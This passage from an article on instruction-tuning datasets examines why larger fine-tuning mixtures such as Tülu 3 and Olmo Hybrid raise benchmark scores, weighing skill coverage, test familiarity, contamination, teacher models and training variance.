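| WildChat conversations | 100,000 | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2: 12.4 to 7.5 |
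| Safety data | 111,000 | 58.0 | Safety: 93.1 to 74.7 |
| Persona data | 285,000 | 58.6 | IFEval: 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Mathematics data | 334,000 | 58.2 | GSM8K: 76.2 to 64.1; MATH: 31.5 to 23.5 |

The persona data consists of problems in mathematics, code and instruction following. To make them more varied, the developers had a model write each one from the viewpoint of an invented person, such as a machine-learning researcher. The persona and mathematics rows overlap because about 220,000 of the persona examples are mathematics problems.

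Most of these drops in the average come from one or two tests. Removing the mathematics data lowered the average by 1.9 points, of which GSM8K and MATH account for 1.7. When the persona data was removed, the entire drop came from IFEval, and when the safety data was removed, three quarters of the drop came from the safety score. The exception was WildChat, whose removal lowered ten of the twelve scores, most of them by less than 3 points, so varied conversations seem to have helped more generally.

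### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

Newer open recipes use millions of examples. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two fine-tuning datasets, Dolci Think for a model that reasons at length and Dolci Instruct for an ordinary assistant. Both models then go through preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and through reinforcement learning.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), published in April, builds on these datasets and gives exact sizes for its 7-billion-parameter models:

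| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 2,932,239 | 2,153,716 |
| Tokens, including prompts | 47.6 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Epochs | 2 | 2 |

Olmo Hybrid's Think set has only 1.4 times as many examples as its Instruct set but 14 times as many tokens, because reasoning traces are long. It has 2.2 billion more tokens than Olmo 3's Think set, which had 45.4 billion. The developers tripled the weight of the tool-use data, which had made up 2.47% of Olmo 3's tokens, so the extra tokens are repeats of existing examples.

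The base models, teachers and later training stages all changed as mixtures grew from Tülu 1's 490,000 examples to nearly 3 million, so comparing these mixtures does not isolate the effect of dataset size. A developer's decision to use 3 million examples is also weak evidence that the last million were needed, and the curves in *OpenThoughts* stop well short of that size.

### Coverage of more skills

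A long curve for the average can hide short curves for the skills that make it up. Suppose a benchmark suite tests ten unrelated skills. On each one, a model scores 40 after training on 1,250 examples of that skill, gains 5 points with every doubling and stops improving at 10,000. A mixture with equal numbers of each skill gives these results:

| Examples in the mixture | Examples of each skill | Average score |
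|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 1,250 | 40 |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 45 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 55 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 55 |

The average rises until the mixture has 100,000 examples, although no skill benefits from more than 10,000. The rise lasts longer in an uneven mixture, because a skill that makes up 1% of the data reaches 10,000 examples only when the mixture has a million. The data aimed at IFEval makes up about 3% of the Tülu 3 mixture, so a sample of 100,000 would contain about 3,200 of these examples.

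Plotting each skill's score against the number of examples of that skill would show whether large mixtures raise average scores by covering more skills. If they do, each skill's curve will flatten early while the average keeps rising. Tülu 3's removal experiments fit this explanation, since removing one kind of data mostly hurt scores on the benchmarks for the matching skill.

Coverage doesn't explain all of the gains in Tülu 3. GSM8K scores were still rising at the full mixture size, which included about 334,000 mathematics examples. Mathematics seems to keep improving with more data even when there is already a lot of it, as it did in the experiments on single abilities, perhaps because it consists of many smaller skills.

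The choice of tests also affects how much a broader mixture can raise the average score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 7,000 models and estimated the score that only the top 2% of tuned models exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. Untuned base models were already close to that score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on the hardest MATH problems and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Fine-tuning data therefore has more room to raise the average on a suite with many mathematics and instruction-following tests than on a suite of knowledge questions.

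### Familiarity with the test

A model can also score higher by learning how a particular test works. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. For example, a developer who knows that a model will face multiple-choice science questions might train it on other multiple-choice science questions. The test questions stay out of the training data, so this isn't cheating, but it makes comparisons unfair if one model has had much more of this training than another.

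They correct for this by giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. For example, an older and a newer model with equal pretraining compute might score 35 and 50 on a multiple-choice test. If both score 55 after training on the same set of similar questions, the 15-point gap came from the newer model's earlier training on such questions. If the newer model still leads by 15 points, it has some other advantage.

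Before the correction, newer models appeared to make better use of their pretraining compute on MMLU. Afterwards, old and new models followed the same scaling law, so the newer models no longer had a systematic advantage. Accuracy still rose with compute, so the correction had not simply made all models equal.

The correction also weakened the evidence for "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after equal training on the task, MMLU accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale, and most of the sudden jumps they examined largely vanished. Many of the smaller models may have scored poorly more because they lacked training on the task than because they lacked the underlying ability.

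These results compare generations of models, so they don't measure how much familiarity a larger instruction mixture provides. Researchers could measure it by giving the same extra practice to a model trained on a small mixture and a model trained on a large one. If the gap between their scores closed, the practice might have taught a missing skill as well as a format. Testing the same skill in an unfamiliar format would help separate the two effects.

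Tülu 3 came close to running this second test. Its developers built a separate suite of evaluations and did not look at the scores while choosing their data. The suite includes DeepMind Mathematics, which covers 56 kinds of problem, and IFEval-OOD, which has 52 constraints absent from IFEval, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

| Component removed | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
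|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The mathematics data raised scores on both mathematics tests by 8 or 9 points, so it taught a skill that carried over. The persona data raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not raise the IFEval-OOD score. The persona data includes 29,980 examples written to cover the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval, and the model apparently learned those constraints without getting better at following new ones. IFEval-OOD may be too hard to reveal a small improvement, but an improvement close to 19 points would have been obvious.

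Other developers' models show a similar gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 80.6 on IFEval and 26.1 on IFEval-OOD. Some of that gap must come from IFEval-OOD's harder constraints, so it is weaker evidence of overfitting than the removal experiment.

Familiarity with one test can lower the score on another. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. Tülu 3's models also used LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it wasn't needed. *Tulu 3* reports that this often disrupted the reasoning and the automatic scoring.

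### Leaked test questions

Larger mixtures are more likely to contain benchmark questions. Tülu 3 checked for them by comparing eight-token sequences in test questions and training prompts. It counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens belonged to sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. This method catches small changes, such as different numbers in a mathematics problem, but can miss paraphrases.

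They considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. They discarded any dataset contaminated with the unseen suite. If a dataset was contaminated with the tests used during development, they discarded it only when doing so had little effect on performance, and otherwise removed the matching examples. They removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset that overlapped with MATH, and 5.4% of the WildChat conversations with GPT-4, which overlapped with the safety tests. They also removed 0.7% of one safety dataset and 1.1% of another.

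Several rounds of this cleaning caused only small drops in performance. The drops may overstate the effect of leakage, because the removed examples could also have been useful for training. The 2% rule still lets some leaks through. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a dataset could contain 26 of them and still pass. If the model had memorised all 26 and would otherwise have failed them, its score would rise by only 2 points. Several datasets containing different test questions could together raise it further.

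Comparing a model's accuracy on old questions and equally hard new ones would separate leakage from the other explanations. Higher accuracy on the old questions would suggest memorisation, because coverage and familiarity should help with both. Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for signs that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME competition, but found no clear evidence of it.

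Paraphrased questions remain the hardest to find. Tülu 3's developers tried comparing prompts by meaning but couldn't reliably tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) looks for exact matches and near-duplicates, and also assesses meaning. It compares only 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, so checking each possible match closely is much easier than with Tülu 3's 939,344 prompts.

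### Skills copied from a stronger model

Stronger models wrote the responses for many of the examples added to recent mixtures. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote the solutions to the persona mathematics problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the persona Python programs. Enlarging the mixture therefore adds more responses from stronger models as well as more tasks.

Tülu 1's two mixtures give some idea of what responses from OpenAI's models add. Including the three datasets that contain them raised the 13-billion-parameter model's chat win rate from 35.0% to 56.5% and its code score from 25.0 to 35.9, while MMLU fell slightly, from 50.2 to 49.3. But the additions also nearly doubled the number of examples, and one of the three datasets consists of programming problems, so the code gain could come from better coverage of programming.

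Some of the chat gain probably came from style. GPT-4 gave the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger mixture a higher win rate than the 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. But when people judged whether each response was acceptable on its own, they accepted more of the 65-billion-parameter model's responses.

A researcher could measure the teacher's contribution by keeping the prompts and the number of examples fixed and changing only which model writes the responses, ideally with similar response lengths. Repeating this at several dataset sizes would show whether more data helps only when a stronger model wrote it. Kopiczko and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment with two teachers, and the benefit grew with the number of traces only for the stronger teacher.

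The teacher can't account for all of a tuned model's ability, though. Tülu 3's developers trained several base models on the same mixture, so the teachers' responses were identical:

| Base model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 56.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 91.1 |

The two Qwen models are slightly smaller than Llama 3.1 8B but scored 18 and 25 points higher on MATH. Much of their math ability must have come from pretraining, or pretraining at least made it easier for them to learn from the same solutions.

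### When more data lowers a score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, tested how three kinds of data affect one another. They took 20,000 examples each from Alpaca (general requests), CodeAlpaca (programming) and P3, the collection of rewritten language datasets behind T0, and trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on every combination. GPT-4 graded the chat responses, and the researchers put the grades on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives some results for the larger model.

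| Training data | Average of six language tests | HumanEval | Chat rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 61.1 | 0.3 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca | 61.0 | 15.1 | 64.0 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 61.0 | 8.3 | 61.0 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 59.5 | 17.1 | 65.6 |
| All three | 61.0 | 20.2 | 61.4 |

Adding P3 to Alpaca doubled the number of examples but lowered the chat rating by 3 points. Adding it to Alpaca and CodeAlpaca lowered the rating by 4.2 points. The same additions lowered the smaller model's ratings by 2.4 and 1.6 points. P3's responses are often very short, which is probably a bad style for a chat assistant to learn.

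Coding ability was easier to restore. Training on Alpaca and P3 together lowered the model's HumanEval score from 15.4 to 8.3, but including CodeAlpaca in the mixture raised it to 20.2. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca and CodeAlpaca without P3 gave the best code score. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of varied instructions, though results from two model sizes on a 164-problem test are weak evidence for this.

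They also varied the amount of data, keeping the three kinds in equal numbers, and found that the 7-billion-parameter model's language and code scores levelled off beyond 10,000 examples. The largest mixture had 20,000, so the plateau covers only one doubling. The coverage explanation would still predict it, since the mixture added no new kinds of data as it grew.

The datasets in Tülu 3's mixture interfered with each other less. Removing the safety data left most other scores about the same. Removing WildChat raised the safety score from 93.1 to 95.2, and removing the persona data raised the TruthfulQA score by 2.1 points. The developers had already cut down some of the largest datasets and dropped weaker ones, so the worst conflicts may have disappeared before these experiments.

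### Seeds, chosen benchmarks and later training

Removing a component from the recipe changed the Tülu 3 average by only 1 or 2 points, so random variation between training runs matters. Across five random seeds, the 8-billion-parameter model's average ranged from 59.8 to 60.1, which suggests that the drops in the removal experiments are real, although the full mixture had a slight advantage because the developers reported its best run. At 70 billion parameters, three seeds ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a single comparison could easily miss a 2-point effect. Small technical choices can matter as much as a dataset. In an earlier version of the recipe, the average varied from 51.6 to 53.0 when only the markers separating the user's turns from the model's were changed.

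Removing a component also makes the training set smaller. Without its mathematics data, the Tülu 3 mixture has 36% fewer examples, so the model gets roughly 36% fewer updates over the same number of epochs. Replacing the removed examples with an equal number from the other sources would show whether mathematics data helps more than additional data of other kinds.

Benchmarks used to choose training data can overstate its value. Removing the persona data lowered the average score by 4.3 points on five of the tests used in development, but by only 0.5 points on five unseen tests of the same skills.

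Later training can change scores by more than any of these components did. The table follows the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model through its three stages:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
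| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Preference tuning added 21 points on AlpacaEval 2, about four times the drop from removing WildChat. The removal experiments stop after supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether preference tuning would erase that gap by helping the model trained without WildChat more, or widen it by building on what the other model learned from WildChat. To find out, a developer would have to train both models through every later stage.
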